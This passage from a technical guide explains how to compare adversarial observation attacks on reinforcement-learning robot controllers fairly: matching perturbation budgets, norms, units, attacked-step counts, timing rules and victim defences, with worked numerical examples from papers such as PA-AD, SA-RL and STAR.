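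These differences affect what a lower attacked return shows. If a new attack that uses gradients and rewards beats an older one that uses only rewards, the reason may be a better search algorithm or the access to gradients. Sun and colleagues note, when comparing PA-AD with SA-RL, that PA-AD requires additional knowledge of the victim and that SA-RL suits black-box settings. PA-AD's advantage on Ant therefore reflects both its smaller search space and its access to the policy's gradients, and the published results don't separate the two. Running PA-AD's actor on an imitator of the victim could separate them, because it would remove the access to the victim's weights but keep the small search space. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar approach using a proxy agent trained in the same environment, but leave it to future work.

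Whether unequal access is a flaw depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know how badly their own policy can fail has the weights, the simulator and the rewards, and should use whichever attack gives the lowest return. Sun and colleagues make this case for PA-AD, which they consider more useful to defenders than to attackers. But a paper that claims a better algorithm should compare attacks that use the same information, or state next to the result what extra access the winning attack had.

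By this standard, Robust Sarsa is a closer match for PA-AD than SA-RL is. Robust Sarsa and PA-AD both use the victim's gradients, the simulator and the rewards, and PA-AD reduced the return more on all four undefended victims. Their access is still not quite equal, because Robust Sarsa learns only from unperturbed episodes, while PA-AD trains its attack on the victim for millions of steps before the test.

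## Giving every attack the same perturbation budget

Attacks that use the same information about a victim can still differ in how far they may shift its observations. Papers usually report that limit as one number, ε. Two papers that both report ε = 0.15 may allow different perturbations, because they can differ in the norm, the units, the coordinates that the attack may change, and whether the limit applies to each step or to a whole episode. A tester therefore has to fix all four along with ε.

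### The customary values

Attacks are usually limited in L∞ norm to ε = 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The Hopper and Walker2d values come from the 2020 SA-MDP paper by Zhang and colleagues, who also used 0.075 for a humanoid robot. They state that the norm applies to normalised states, so ε counts standard deviations, not radians or metres per second. The HalfCheetah and Ant values come from the 2021 paper, where Zhang and colleagues say they set their budgets "similarly" to the earlier ones. Reading 0.15 as a normalised value therefore relies on the 2020 paper. Anyone who re-runs the tests can confirm it by checking whether the code applies the perturbation before or after the victim's normaliser.

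For Ant victims trained with DDPG, the 2020 experiments used a different budget, 0.2 times the standard deviation of each state variable. Zhang and colleagues computed these standard deviations from data on the undefended agent. The SA-MDP's results hold for any allowed set B(s), so the framework gives no reason to choose any of these budgets over another. They are mainly useful for testing a new attack under the same conditions as older ones.

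### Boxes and balls

Let δ = ŝ − s be the error that the attack adds to an observation with d coordinates. An L∞ limit requires every |δ_i| to be at most ε, so the allowed errors fill a box. An L2 limit requires √(δ_1² + … + δ_d²) to be at most ε, so the allowed errors fill a ball. The longest errors in the box are at its corners, where all d coordinates have size ε and the L2 length is ε√d. Uniform random noise in the box is typically much shorter, with a root-mean-square L2 length of ε√(d/3).

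| Task | Coordinates | ε (L∞) | Longest error, L2 | Typical uniform noise, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 1.58 | 0.91 |

Ant's ε is twice Hopper's, but its corners lie more than six times as far from the true state.

An L2 attack and an L∞ attack with the same ε have unequal budgets. The L∞ attack can use every perturbation available to the L2 attack and many more, because the L2 ball of radius ε fits inside the L∞ box and leaves its corners empty. In 11 dimensions, the ball fills less than a thousandth of the box's volume.

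The invented Hopper victim from the first section, whose 11 weights are each 0.8 or −0.8, shows the effect on a torque. The largest possible change in a weighted sum is ε times the sum of the absolute weights under an L∞ limit, and ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights under an L2 limit. With ε = 0.075, the L∞ attack can change the torque by up to 0.66 and the L2 attack by up to 0.20.

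No single conversion factor removes this difference. The two attacks move the torque equally if it depends on only one reading, but if it depends equally on all d readings, the L∞ attack moves it √d times as far, which is 3.3 times on Hopper and 10.5 times on Ant. Raising the L2 radius to ε√d overcorrects, because the L2 attack could then put its whole perturbation into one reading. On Ant, it could shift that reading by 1.58 standard deviations, while the L∞ attack could shift it by at most 0.15.

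The cleanest solution is to rewrite one attack for the other's norm. A one-step L2 gradient attack becomes an L∞ attack if it uses the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient divided by its length. If rewriting is impractical, running the L2 attack at radius ε and again at ε√d can still settle some comparisons with an L∞ attack of radius ε. If the L2 attack wins at radius ε, it does so with fewer allowed perturbations than the L∞ attack. If it loses at ε√d, it does so despite having more. The comparison remains open if the L2 attack loses at ε but wins at ε√d.

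### Raw and normalised units

Many victims do not read the simulator's numbers directly. A normaliser first converts each reading s_i to

z_i = (s_i − m_i) / σ_i

where m_i and σ_i are the running mean and standard deviation of that reading during training. An error of ε in z_i is an error of ε·σ_i in the physical quantity, so the same ε allows large errors in readings that vary widely and small errors in readings that hardly vary.

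Take two readings with invented standard deviations and ε = 0.075:

| Reading | Standard deviation | Largest error if ε is normalised | Largest error if ε is raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso lean | 0.08 rad | 0.006 rad (0.3°) | 0.075 rad (4.3°) |
| Joint speed | 4 rad/s | 0.3 rad/s | 0.075 rad/s |

The raw limit lets the attack misreport the Hopper's lean by more than a third of the 0.2 rad at which an episode ends. That error is 12.5 times what the normalised limit allows. For the joint speed, the raw limit is four times tighter than the normalised one. Each limit is looser on one of the two measurements, so which one is more dangerous depends on whether the victim relies more on its lean or on its joint speeds.

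The standard deviation also depends on the victim. Suppose another Hopper policy swayed more in training and has a standard deviation of 0.16 rad for its lean. The same normalised ε then allows an error of 0.012 rad, twice as much as before. This does not affect a comparison of attacks on one victim, because they all get the same physical limits, but it does affect a comparison between victims. If a defence happened to produce a steadier gait, its σ_i would be smaller, the attacker would be limited to smaller physical errors, and part of the defence's apparent robustness would come from that smaller budget.

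The normaliser must also stop updating before the test. If it keeps updating, the unusual poses that an attack causes will change m_i and σ_i, and the victim will respond differently to the same true state later in the test, even though its network weights are constant.

Some recent work sets limits in raw units instead. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attack controllers trained to respect safety constraints, using only recorded demonstrations of safe behaviour as information about the victim. They apply an L∞ limit to every coordinate at every step, before any normalisation inside the victim. They note that this makes their budgets specific to each environment. The limits run from 0.05 to 0.20 on three simulated car and drone tasks, from 0.01 to 0.05 on a fourth, and from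 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator. The driving budget isn't necessarily the strictest, because the numbers measure different quantities.

A raw limit suits this threat model because an attacker who tampers with a sensor and knows nothing of the victim's internals can't express an error in the victim's standard deviations. A raw limit also stays the same from one victim to the next. But a single raw number sets the same limit for angles in radians and velocities in radians per second. It is better to give each coordinate its own physical limit, ε·σ_i, with σ_i taken from one reference dataset for all victims. The 2020 DDPG experiments did this with the undefended agent's data. Publishing the list of limits would remove any doubt about units.

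### Coordinates and time

The number of coordinates an attack may alter is also part of its budget. On the 111-coordinate Ant, an attack limited to the 27 positions and velocities can reach an L2 length of 0.78 at the customary ε, while one that may also alter the 84 contact forces can reach 1.58. If a software fault holds those forces at zero, as users have reported for some older versions, the two ways of applying a normalised limit no longer agree. Clipping after the normaliser lets the attack shift each of these inputs by 0.15, but scaling by the standard deviation, which is zero, allows no shift.

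A simulated sensor may also have a valid range, and a tester has to decide whether false readings must stay within it. Fan and colleagues enforce both the range and the budget. If one attack has to stay within the range and another doesn't, the two are allowed different errors even when they use the same ε, norm and units.

The usual limit applies to each step separately. A limit on the whole episode would let an attack concentrate its perturbations on the moments when the robot is most vulnerable. For instance, if the L∞ sizes of the perturbations could sum to 7.5 over a 1,000-step Hopper episode, an attack could use perturbations of 0.0075 at every step or 0.075 at 100 chosen steps. An attack that topples the robot at step 200 would also leave some of its budget unused. The next section covers further limits on the number of attacked steps and on the change between steps.

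### Enforcing the limit in one place

Each published attack has its own code for keeping perturbations within ε, and small differences in that code change the budget. For example, the printed algorithm for the critic-based attack uses only half of ε, so setting ε to 0.15 for both this attack and FGSM gives FGSM twice the range.

The remedy is to take the limit out of the attacks and put it in shared code between the attack and the victim. At each step, this code would:

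1. Receive the true state and the false state that the attack proposes.
2. Convert the difference to the agreed units, and set it to zero for any coordinate that the attack may not change.
3. Project what remains onto the allowed set. For an L∞ limit, this means clipping each coordinate to the range −ε to ε. For an L2 limit, it means shrinking the whole vector to length ε if it is longer.
4. Pass the result to the victim and record the error actually applied.

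The attack should also train or search under the same projection. Suppose an attack built for an L2 limit of 0.25 puts the full 0.25 into one reading. Clipping that error to 0.075 afterwards removes 70% of it and leaves the other ten readings unchanged. An attack that searched within the box from the start could have changed all eleven readings by up to 0.075 each and done much more damage.

Projection keeps an attack within the perturbation budget, but it doesn't ensure that the attack can use the full budget. If a gradient search takes steps that are too small or too few, it can't reach the edge of the allowed box. Fan and colleagues start their search at zero error and take 25 steps of 0.05ε each, so a coordinate can travel up to 1.25ε, which is enough to reach the edge at ε. With ten steps of the same size, it could travel at most 0.5ε, or half the stated budget.

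For this reason, the log should record the largest coordinate error at each step, the L2 length, and the share of coordinates at their limit. Low values don't prove a fault. As the Hopper's thigh torque showed, a moderate error can do more harm than the largest one, so a good attack may stay below the limit. But if an attack's errors never exceed 0.5ε on any coordinate, at any step, in any episode, the more likely explanation is a limit in its code. Random noise that randomises only the sign is a useful reference because it always uses the full ε. Fan and colleagues include this baseline alongside uniform noise.

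### Attacked return as a function of ε

Even when all attacks get the same budget, the size of that budget can determine which attack lowers the return most. The invented numbers below are for two attacks on one victim, whose clean return is 4,500. One attack follows the victim's gradients at each step, and the other learns from rewards alone.

| ε | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|
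| 0.025 | 3,400 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,300 | 2,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,500 | 900 |
| 0.20 | 950 | 900 |

Testing only ε = 0.05 would make the gradient attack look stronger, while testing only ε = 0.10 would make the learned attack look much stronger. A plausible explanation is that, with a small budget, the learned attack's trial perturbations barely change the return, so it has little to learn from, while the gradient still gives a useful direction. With a larger budget, the learned attack's ability to plan over many steps may matter more. The curves do little to distinguish the attacks near the ends of the range. Both returns approach the clean return as ε approaches zero, and they may again be nearly equal once ε is large enough for almost any competent attack to topple the robot at once.

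Zhang and colleagues plotted five attacks against ε in 2020 but did not mention any of the curves crossing. Fan and colleagues' 2026 results for their demonstration-guided attack give some evidence that rankings depend on the budget. The team tested five environments at three budgets each and scored the attacks by the safety violations they caused. The new attack beat every baseline with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions, and in 7 of those 12 it also beat reference attacks that used the victim's critics. Because 7 is not a multiple of 3, the new attack must have beaten all its rivals at some budgets but not others in at least one environment, although the counts alone don't show whether those margins exceeded chance.

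Curves for different victims can be misleading in the same way. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned HalfCheetah agents, each against attacks of a constant size. Each agent became robust to attacks of that size, but this robustness transferred poorly to much smaller or larger attacks. Testing such an agent only at its training ε would therefore overstate its robustness.

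A tester should therefore choose a range of budgets before seeing any results, from one that hardly affects the victim to one that ruins it, and include the customary value. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the victim's worst-case return can't rise as the budget ε grows. If the measured return rises by more than chance would explain, the search at the larger budget missed a stronger attack. The tester can correct the curve by also running the attack found at the smaller budget, unchanged, at the larger one and keeping whichever attack lowers the return more.

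### Budgets for observations, actions and dynamics

An ε of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation for a normalised observation, but a twentieth of the full range for a torque between −1 and 1. For a torso 0.3 long, it could mean a change of 0.1 or 10%. The change in torso length would also normally last for the whole episode instead of varying from step to step.

Expressing all three limits in common units would not make them equal, because an observation error affects the action only through the victim's policy. In the Hopper example, an observation budget of 0.075 moves the thigh torque by 0.66, while an action attack with the same numerical budget moves it by 0.075. If the victim's weights were 0.08 instead of 0.8, the observation attack would move the torque by 0.066, slightly less than the action attack. The relative effect of the two budgets therefore depends on the victim, and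 defences that smooth a policy's response deliberately change it. A comparison between observation and action attacks needs a physical justification for each limit, such as the error of a given sensor and the tolerance of a given motor.

### Regulating strength by the return still achievable

Schott and colleagues propose defining an attack's strength by its consequences instead of by a distance. They designed the method for adversarial training, in which an agent learns under attack. A constant budget works badly there because states differ in how much error they tolerate. In open terrain, an agent can recover from a badly corrupted observation, but on a narrow bridge it must cross, the same corruption can make the task impossible, and then the agent learns nothing.

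Their definition compares three values for an action a in a state s. Q*(s, a) is the best expected discounted reward achievable without an attack. Q*_worst(s, a) is the best achievable under the strongest attack in the allowed set, and Q*_ξ(s, a) is the best achievable under some attack ξ. The attack is α-reward-preserving at that state and action if

Q*_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q*_worst(s, a) + α · [Q*(s, a) − Q*_worst(s, a)]

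If the best achievable value is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, then at α = 0.6 an attack must leave a value of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable. At α = 0 any attack in the set qualifies, and at α = 1 only attacks that do not reduce the value an optimal agent can achieve qualify.

"Achievable" means achievable by an agent that has adapted to the attack as well as possible, so the definition guarantees no minimum return for a frozen victim. Suppose an attack always adds the same error to a Hopper's lean reading. An adapted agent could subtract the error and lose nothing, so the attack is reward-preserving even at α = 1. But a frozen victim that never encountered the error in training might fall over within a second.

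In practice, nobody knows the optimal adapted policy, so Schott and colleagues substitute a reference policy, which during training is a delayed copy of the agent. They split each attack into a direction, which any existing method can supply, and a magnitude η. A trained critic estimates the reference policy's return for each magnitude. At every step, the method selects the largest of 40 candidate magnitudes that still meets the α threshold. The candidates start at the maximum, and each is a quarter smaller than the one before. The training version then draws the actual magnitude at random, mostly from below the selected value, so that the critic is also trained on other magnitudes.

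Their experiments cover observation attacks on HalfCheetah with an L2 limit and three training seeds. Agents fine-tuned with α = 0.6 kept a higher return at every tested magnitude than agents trained with constant or uniformly random magnitudes. The experiment more relevant to evaluation used a fixed agent as its own reference policy, with a maximum magnitude of 0.3. Lower values of α gave larger average perturbations and lower returns, and the return approached its normal level as α approached 1. So α controls the strength of an attack on a fixed agent, at least on this task.

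This budget has a basic problem as a way to rank attacks because, when the victim is its own reference policy, α sets a target for the victim's return, which is what the comparison is supposed to measure. Two attacks that met the target exactly would tie, even if they searched very differently. The tester could instead compare how small a perturbation each attack needs to meet the target, but plotting return against ε already gives a similar comparison without an extra critic whose errors could favour one attack.

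The lower end of the scale also depends on the attack. Suppose a HalfCheetah agent has a clean return of 7,000, and that at the maximum magnitude a weak attack reduces the return to 5,000 and a strong one reduces it to 0. If the same rule applied to whole-episode returns, α = 0.6 would set a target of 6,200 for the weak attack and 4,200 for the strong one. Results at the same α are comparable only if both attacks use the same lower reference value, which the tester would have to fix separately.

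The original definition, which uses an adapted agent, could be more useful for judging victims than for ranking attacks. If even an agent trained specifically against an attack can't do well under it, a victim's low return is better evidence that the budget is too large than that the victim is weak. Checking this requires training at least one new agent for each attack and budget. If the adapted agent does well, the task is still solvable, but a bad result may only mean that the agent trained poorly.

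The idea may also help testers choose budgets for different parts of the control loop. A tester could pick one reference attack on observations and one on actions, set their budgets so that each lowers the same victim to the same return, and then rank other observation attacks and action attacks separately under those budgets. The match would hold only for that victim and those reference attacks. Schott and colleagues formulate their method for attacks on dynamics as well as observations, but leave the experiments on dynamics to future work.

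## Matching the steps at which attacks may act

Two attacks with the same ε still have unequal budgets if one may act at every step and the other at only a tenth of them. The SA-MDP lets an attacker change the observation at every step, base each change on the current true state, and reverse its perturbation from one step to the next. Testers can restrict each of these freedoms separately, so when they compare attacks they have to state how many steps each attack may alter, what the attacker knows when it acts, and how fast its perturbations may change.

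### Counts and percentages

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a step budget to the attacker's problem. In an episode of L steps, let b_t be 1 if the attacker acts at step t and 0 if it doesn't, let δ_t be the perturbation, and let Γ be the largest number of steps it may attack. The attacker then has to

minimise the victim's expected return over all b_t and δ_t, where ŝ_t = s_t + b_t · δ_t and b_1 + … + b_L ≤ Γ

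Γ is a count, but Lin and colleagues report the share of steps attacked. A share can mislead when the attack itself may end the episode. In an invented example on Hopper, one attack acts at every step and topples the robot after 150 steps, while a "25%" attack leaves it standing for the full 1,000 steps and acts at 250 of them, which is 100 more than the first attack.

| Attack (invented) | Episode length | Attacked steps | Share of steps survived | Share of the 1,000-step maximum |
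|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 150 | 150 | 100% | 15% |
| "25%" | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 25% |

The attack described as sparse acted 100 more times than the attack that acted at every step. On HalfCheetah, the two percentages are equal because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. On the other three tasks, a paper has to report both the number of attacked steps and the episode length, because neither can be calculated from the percentage alone.

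### Threshold rules

With L steps there are 2^L possible schedules, so Lin and colleagues choose the steps by a rule of thumb. In the video game Pong, a false observation does nothing while the ball is far from the agent's paddle, but can make the agent miss when the ball is close. They take the victim's own preferences as a sign of such moments. For a policy that assigns a probability to each action, the preference score is

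c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

The attack acts when c(s) reaches a threshold β, and then searches for an observation that makes the victim take its least preferred action. DQN learns action values, which the attack first has to convert into probabilities. On five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. The attack in *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) similarly acts when the entropy of the action probabilities is low, meaning that the policy is confident.

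Neither rule works as written on a typical MuJoCo victim. The peak density of a PPO policy's action distribution depends only on its covariance, which doesn't vary with the state, and the density approaches zero far from the mean, so c(s) is the same in every state. The entropy is also constant, so under either rule the attacker would act at every step or at none. A deterministic DDPG policy has no action distribution from which to compute c(s) or the entropy.

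An adaptation could replace the preference with the loss that an attack can cause at the current step:

g(s) = Q(s, π(s)) − min over ŝ in B(s) of Q(s, π(ŝ))

Here Q could be the value function that Robust Sarsa trains. This function assumes that the victim acts normally after the current step, which is a better approximation when most later steps are unattacked. But toppling a Hopper may take several perturbed steps in a row. Each step's gap may then be small, so a threshold on g could miss the start of a damaging sequence.

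Other rules choose "critical points" in different ways, so the phrase "attacks at critical steps" doesn't identify a specific method. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) describes a rule by Kos and Song that attacks when the victim's value estimate exceeds a threshold. PPO's value network can supply that estimate, although a state can have a high value and still be hard to disrupt. Li and colleagues also note that some rules are nearly opposites. One attacks when the victim strongly prefers an action, while another tries to stay stealthy by attacking when the victim's action values are nearly equal.

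*Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) included a random-timing baseline in tests on a simulated robot arm with four torques. The DQN-trained arm scored 30.2 without an attack, 22.8 when attacked at random steps, and 5.2 when attacked at steps selected by the rule from 2017. The paper's white-box rule, which adjusts the weights of the actions as it runs, reduced the score to 4.2, and a black-box timing policy reduced it to 6.4.

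The comparison can't establish that the large gap between 22.8 and 5.2 is due to timing. The random baseline could act at most 40 times per episode. The 2017 rule and the white-box rule acted whenever their score passed a threshold, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Each reported score also averages over three kinds of interference (zeroed readings, smoothed readings and FGSM), so it might not show that a rule works well with only one of them.

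### Training the attacker to choose its steps

A fixed threshold ignores how many attacks remain. Let V_k(s) be the lowest expected future return that an attacker can force from state s with k attacks left. If the 1,000-step limit is ignored, it satisfies

V_k(s) = min { E[r + V_k(s′)] after the true observation, min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + V_(k−1)(s′)] }

The attacker should act only if the damage from attacking now outweighs the loss of one later attack. A step worth attacking with 100 attacks left may not be worth attacking with only one left. A learned attack with a step cap therefore needs the state and the number of attacks left, k, as inputs. It also needs the time left if the episode may run to its limit.

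In *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021) train a timing policy for continuous control called the Tentative Frame Attack. The policy learns when to apply perturbations that a fixed adversary computes. They claim in the abstract that it outperforms the "full-timed" attack, which acts at every step, but they give no step counts or returns there.

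An attacker that may act at every step can also leave any observation unchanged, so with the best possible perturbations, more opportunities can't make an attack weaker. But a fixed adversary may compute perturbations that help the victim, as MAD does when it happens to speed the robot up, and a timing policy can skip those steps. The timing policy's advantage over the full-timed attack would then come partly from avoiding perturbations that help the victim, and a better adversary might remove that advantage.

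These results don't establish how few attacked steps are enough on the standard MuJoCo tasks. The 25% figure comes from games with discrete actions and often sparse rewards, while a walking robot collects reward at nearly every step.

### Attacks that select sensors instead of steps

Two attacks from 2025 have names that suggest selective timing, but both select coordinates of the observation and perturb it at every step. STAR comes from Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. AGMR comes from Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*. In both, a trained network M marks each coordinate as critical (1) or redundant (0) in the current state, and the attack adds

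δ = ε · [β · M(s) + (1 − β) · (1 − M(s))] · sign(∇J)

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1, not the threshold of the 2017 rule. With β = 0.7, the attack moves critical readings by 0.7ε and the others by 0.3ε, so it perturbs every step.

STAR uses a fixed β and also rewards perturbations that tie the victim's actions closely to the state. AGMR computes β by applying a sigmoid to the critical coordinates' share of the average gradient size. That share lies between 0 and 1, so the sigmoid gives a β between 0.5 and 0.73, although the text describes β as approaching 1 when the critical coordinates dominate. As printed, AGMR therefore always moves the "redundant" readings by at least 0.27ε.

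Both papers test four-legged robots in the RaiSim physics simulator rather than MuJoCo, with episodes of up to 400 steps. On the Aliengo robot with ε = 0.025, STAR reduced the average reward per step from 0.941 to 0.622, while the best competing gradient attack reduced it to 0.674. On the ANYmal robot on flat ground with ε = 0.125, AGMR reduced it from 0.975 to 0.623, while the next-best attack reduced it to 0.777. The ANYmal comparison used only 10 episodes per attack, with standard deviations of 0.328 and 0.197. The average reward per step also leaves out the reward a robot loses when a fall ends the episode early.

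STAR and AGMR should be compared with other attacks that act at every step. Neither paper compares its attack with SA-RL or PA-AD, which also plan over the whole episode. To give STAR a step budget, a tester would have to add a separate timing rule.

### The Deep-Attack score

In Deep-Attack, a DQN attacker chooses at each step whether to attack, and a standard method such as PGD computes the perturbation. Li and colleagues argue that return alone measures such an attack poorly, and illustrate this with three cases on Pong, where returns range from −21 to 21.

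| Case | Return | Steps attacked | Attacks that changed the action | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.38 | 56% | 100% | 0.58 |
| 2 | −8.69 | 15% | 100% | 0.78 |
| 3 | −11.44 | 4% | 98% | 0.86 |

Cases 1 and 2 have similar returns although one attacked almost four times as large a share of the steps. This supports reporting the step share next to the return. The combined score goes further and merges them into one number:

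score = ½ · (share of attacks that changed the action − share of steps attacked) + ½ · (21 − return) / 42

The equal weights are a choice, and they produce some odd near-ties. An attack that acts at every step, always changes the action and drives the return to −21 scores 0.5. An attack that changes a single action and leaves the victim with a perfect 21 scores almost the same. A tester who cares about damage would easily prefer the first attack, while one who cares about stealth would just as easily prefer the second.

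The score works poorly for MuJoCo. Almost any perturbation changes a continuous torque slightly, so nearly 100% of attacks would count as successful for every method, including random noise. The share of steps attacked has the same problem as in the Hopper example, since toppling the robot early shortens the episode. HalfCheetah's return also has no natural lower bound to replace −21.

The comparison may also be unfair, because Deep-Attack is trained on this score and the other methods aren't. Even so, with FGSM on Pong, Deep-Attack scored 0.85 and the 2017 rule scored 0.86. Lin and colleagues use "uniform" to mean attacking every step, which can't score above 0.5. But the "uniform" PGD attack on Pong scored 0.81 in the Deep-Attack tests, so by the formula it attacked at most 38% of the steps. It was probably a random-timing baseline, but we can't determine its exact attack rate from the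 score alone.

The three Pong cases can be compared without a combined score. Case 3 is better than the other two on both measures, since it has a lower return and attacks a smaller share of steps. Choosing between cases 1 and 2 depends on whether 0.69 points of return are worth attacking another 41% of the steps, which readers can decide for themselves from a plot of return against attacked steps.

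### What the attacker knows when it acts

A simulator pauses while the attacker reads the true state and computes a false one. Someone attacking a physical robot might have only earlier readings, or receive each reading several steps late. Suppose an attack needs 20 milliseconds to compute a perturbation. On Hopper and Walker2d, where the agent acts every 8 milliseconds, the perturbation would be ready three steps late. On HalfCheetah and Ant, where the agent acts every 50 milliseconds, it would be ready for the next step.

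A delay can affect attacks unequally. If the victim and the simulator are deterministic, an attacker with a copy of each can compute the current state from an old one and its own perturbations, so the delay only adds computation. MAD would instead follow a gradient computed at a pose the robot has already left. SA-RL could learn to allow for the delay, but only if it trained under the same delay. A memory of its recent perturbations would especially help.

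The delay also affects the perturbation budget. In the invented Hopper example from the first section, the lean grew from 0.160 to 0.166 rad in one step, which is 0.075 in normalised units. Repeating the previous reading would therefore use up the whole budget for that coordinate. Shared test code should accept a perturbation δ from the delayed attacker and add it to the current state, because if the attacker instead sends a complete false observation based on an old state, the robot's own movement counts as part of the error.

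Timing rules can also use future information by accident. A tester might record an episode, rank its steps by a score, and attack the top 10% when replaying it from the same start. The tester then knows in advance which steps will score highest, whereas an attacker acting in real time would have to set a score threshold from earlier episodes.

### Limits on changes between steps

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object to perturbations that reverse from one step to the next. Real disturbances tend to persist: a wind blowing southeast now will probably blow in a similar direction a moment later. They keep the usual limit ε on each perturbation and add a limit ε̄ on the change between consecutive ones:

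‖δ_(t+1) − δ_t‖ ≤ ε̄

Most of their tests use ε̄ = ε/5. On Hopper, with ε = 0.075, the perturbation to each reading can therefore change by at most 0.015 per step. Moving from +0.075 to −0.075 takes at least ten steps, or 0.08 seconds, while an attack without this limit can do it in one step. The limit has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε, because two perturbations within ε of zero can't differ by more than that.

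Liang and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with and without the added limit, on a humanoid and the four tasks used here. One agent they attacked was WocaR-PPO, which is trained to keep its worst-case loss small. The coupled attack worked well against it at ε̄ = 0.02 and weakened as they relaxed the limit. They suggest that the limit narrows the attacker's search and that a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than one that alternates.

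The worst coupled attack can't do more damage than the worst unrestricted attack, since every coupled attack is also allowed without the added limit. If the coupled attacker does more damage than the unrestricted one, by more than chance, the unrestricted attacker has failed to find an attack that was available to it. A tester should therefore also enter the coupled attack in the unrestricted comparison. An attack trained without the limit can't be entered in the coupled comparison, because it may break the limit.

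Coupling also makes an attacker's options depend on its previous perturbation, so the attacker must receive that perturbation as an input or store it in memory. Liang and colleagues used networks with memory for both the attackers and the victims.

Under the coupling limit, a single full-sized perturbation can use up several steps of a step cap. With ε̄ = ε/5, an error that starts at zero needs five steps to reach its full size and another five to return to zero. The error is therefore nonzero for nine steps, though only one is at full size. A paper that combines the two limits should state whether the steps spent building up and reducing the error count towards the cap.

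### Separating timing from perturbation

A new attack often changes both when it acts and what it does to the observation. To find out which change matters, a tester can take these steps:

1. Give every attack the same delay and the same limit on changes between steps, and enforce both in the shared code that enforces ε.
2. Choose several step caps in advance, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. Count every step with a non-zero error.
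3. Run every perturbation method under every timing rule, including random timing. Set thresholds on separate episodes, and retrain learned attacks for each cap and timing rule.
4. Plot the attacked return against the average number of steps actually attacked, and report the episode lengths.

Retraining matters because an SA-RL policy trained to attack at every step may start a manoeuvre that it can't finish when a timing rule stops it from attacking. The hard cap matters because a threshold controls only the average number of attacks, so the number in each episode can still vary. A low threshold can also use up the whole cap in the first few seconds.

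These invented returns, for a victim with a clean return of 3,200 and a cap of 100 steps, show why the methods need to be crossed:

| Perturbation | Random timing | Value-gap timing |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Robust Sarsa | 2,600 | 1,500 |

A paper that compared only Robust Sarsa with value-gap timing against MAD with random timing would report an improvement of 1,500 points and might credit all of it to timing. Switching from random to value-gap timing adds 600 points when the attack is MAD, and switching from MAD to Robust Sarsa adds 400 when the timing is random. The other 500 appear only when Robust Sarsa and value-gap timing are combined.

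Li and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on the game Seaquest, swapping perturbation methods among three trained timing policies. The timing policy trained with PGD did at least as well as the other two with every perturbation method. Paired with C&W, a slower attack designed to find very small perturbations, it scored 0.72, while the policy trained with C&W itself scored 0.69. The choice of perturbation mattered about as much as the timing in this experiment. Changing the perturbation under one timing policy moved the score by up to 0.16, and changing the timing policy under one perturbation moved it by up to 0.10.

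Random timing shows how much damage an attack does without choosing its moments, but it also scatters the attacked steps. A rule that attacks in bursts might do more damage because consecutive perturbations add up, even if the bursts come at arbitrary times. To check this, the tester can record which steps the rule attacked in one episode and attack the same step numbers in another. If the second episode lasts long enough, the number and spacing of the attacks stay the same, but their timing no longer depends on the robot's state. If the rule does no more damage than this replayed schedule, choosing when to attack based on the state did not help.

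At a cap of 1,000 steps, a rule that uses its whole allowance attacks every step, so any remaining differences come from the perturbation methods. As with ε, if the return rises with the cap by more than chance would explain, this suggests that the search failed. The tester can correct the curve by also running the smaller cap's attack under the larger cap.

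## Choosing the agents to attack

The ranking of two attacks with the same budget and timing can change with the victim. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL does more damage than PA-AD to a plain PPO agent, but less to SA-PPO, an agent trained to resist perturbations. A comparison therefore needs several kinds of victim. The tester also needs to know how each victim was trained, because a defence usually works better against some attacks than others.

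### How the defences work

SA-PPO adds a smoothness penalty to the ordinary PPO loss:

κ · average over s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(s), π(ŝ)) ]

D measures how far apart the agent's action distributions are at the true and the false state, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. MAD searches for the inner maximum. SA-PPO computes an upper bound on it by convex relaxation, which encloses each nonlinear part of the network between simple limits, instead of running an attack to find it. The agent therefore trains against a bound on changes in its behaviour, whether or not those changes reduce reward. Too much smoothness lowers reward even without an attack. At κ = 1, the Hopper agent of Zhang and colleagues earned only 1,436 when it wasn't attacked, compared with 3,705 at the value they chose.

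RADIAL-PPO also trains against a bound, but its bound takes reward into account. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use interval bound propagation, which passes the whole box of allowed observations through the policy network and tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. This gives lower and upper limits on the probability of any action under any allowed false state. The loss uses the lower limit for recorded actions that turned out better than expected and the upper limit for those that turned out worse. Training minimises a weighted sum of this pessimistic loss and the ordinary one.

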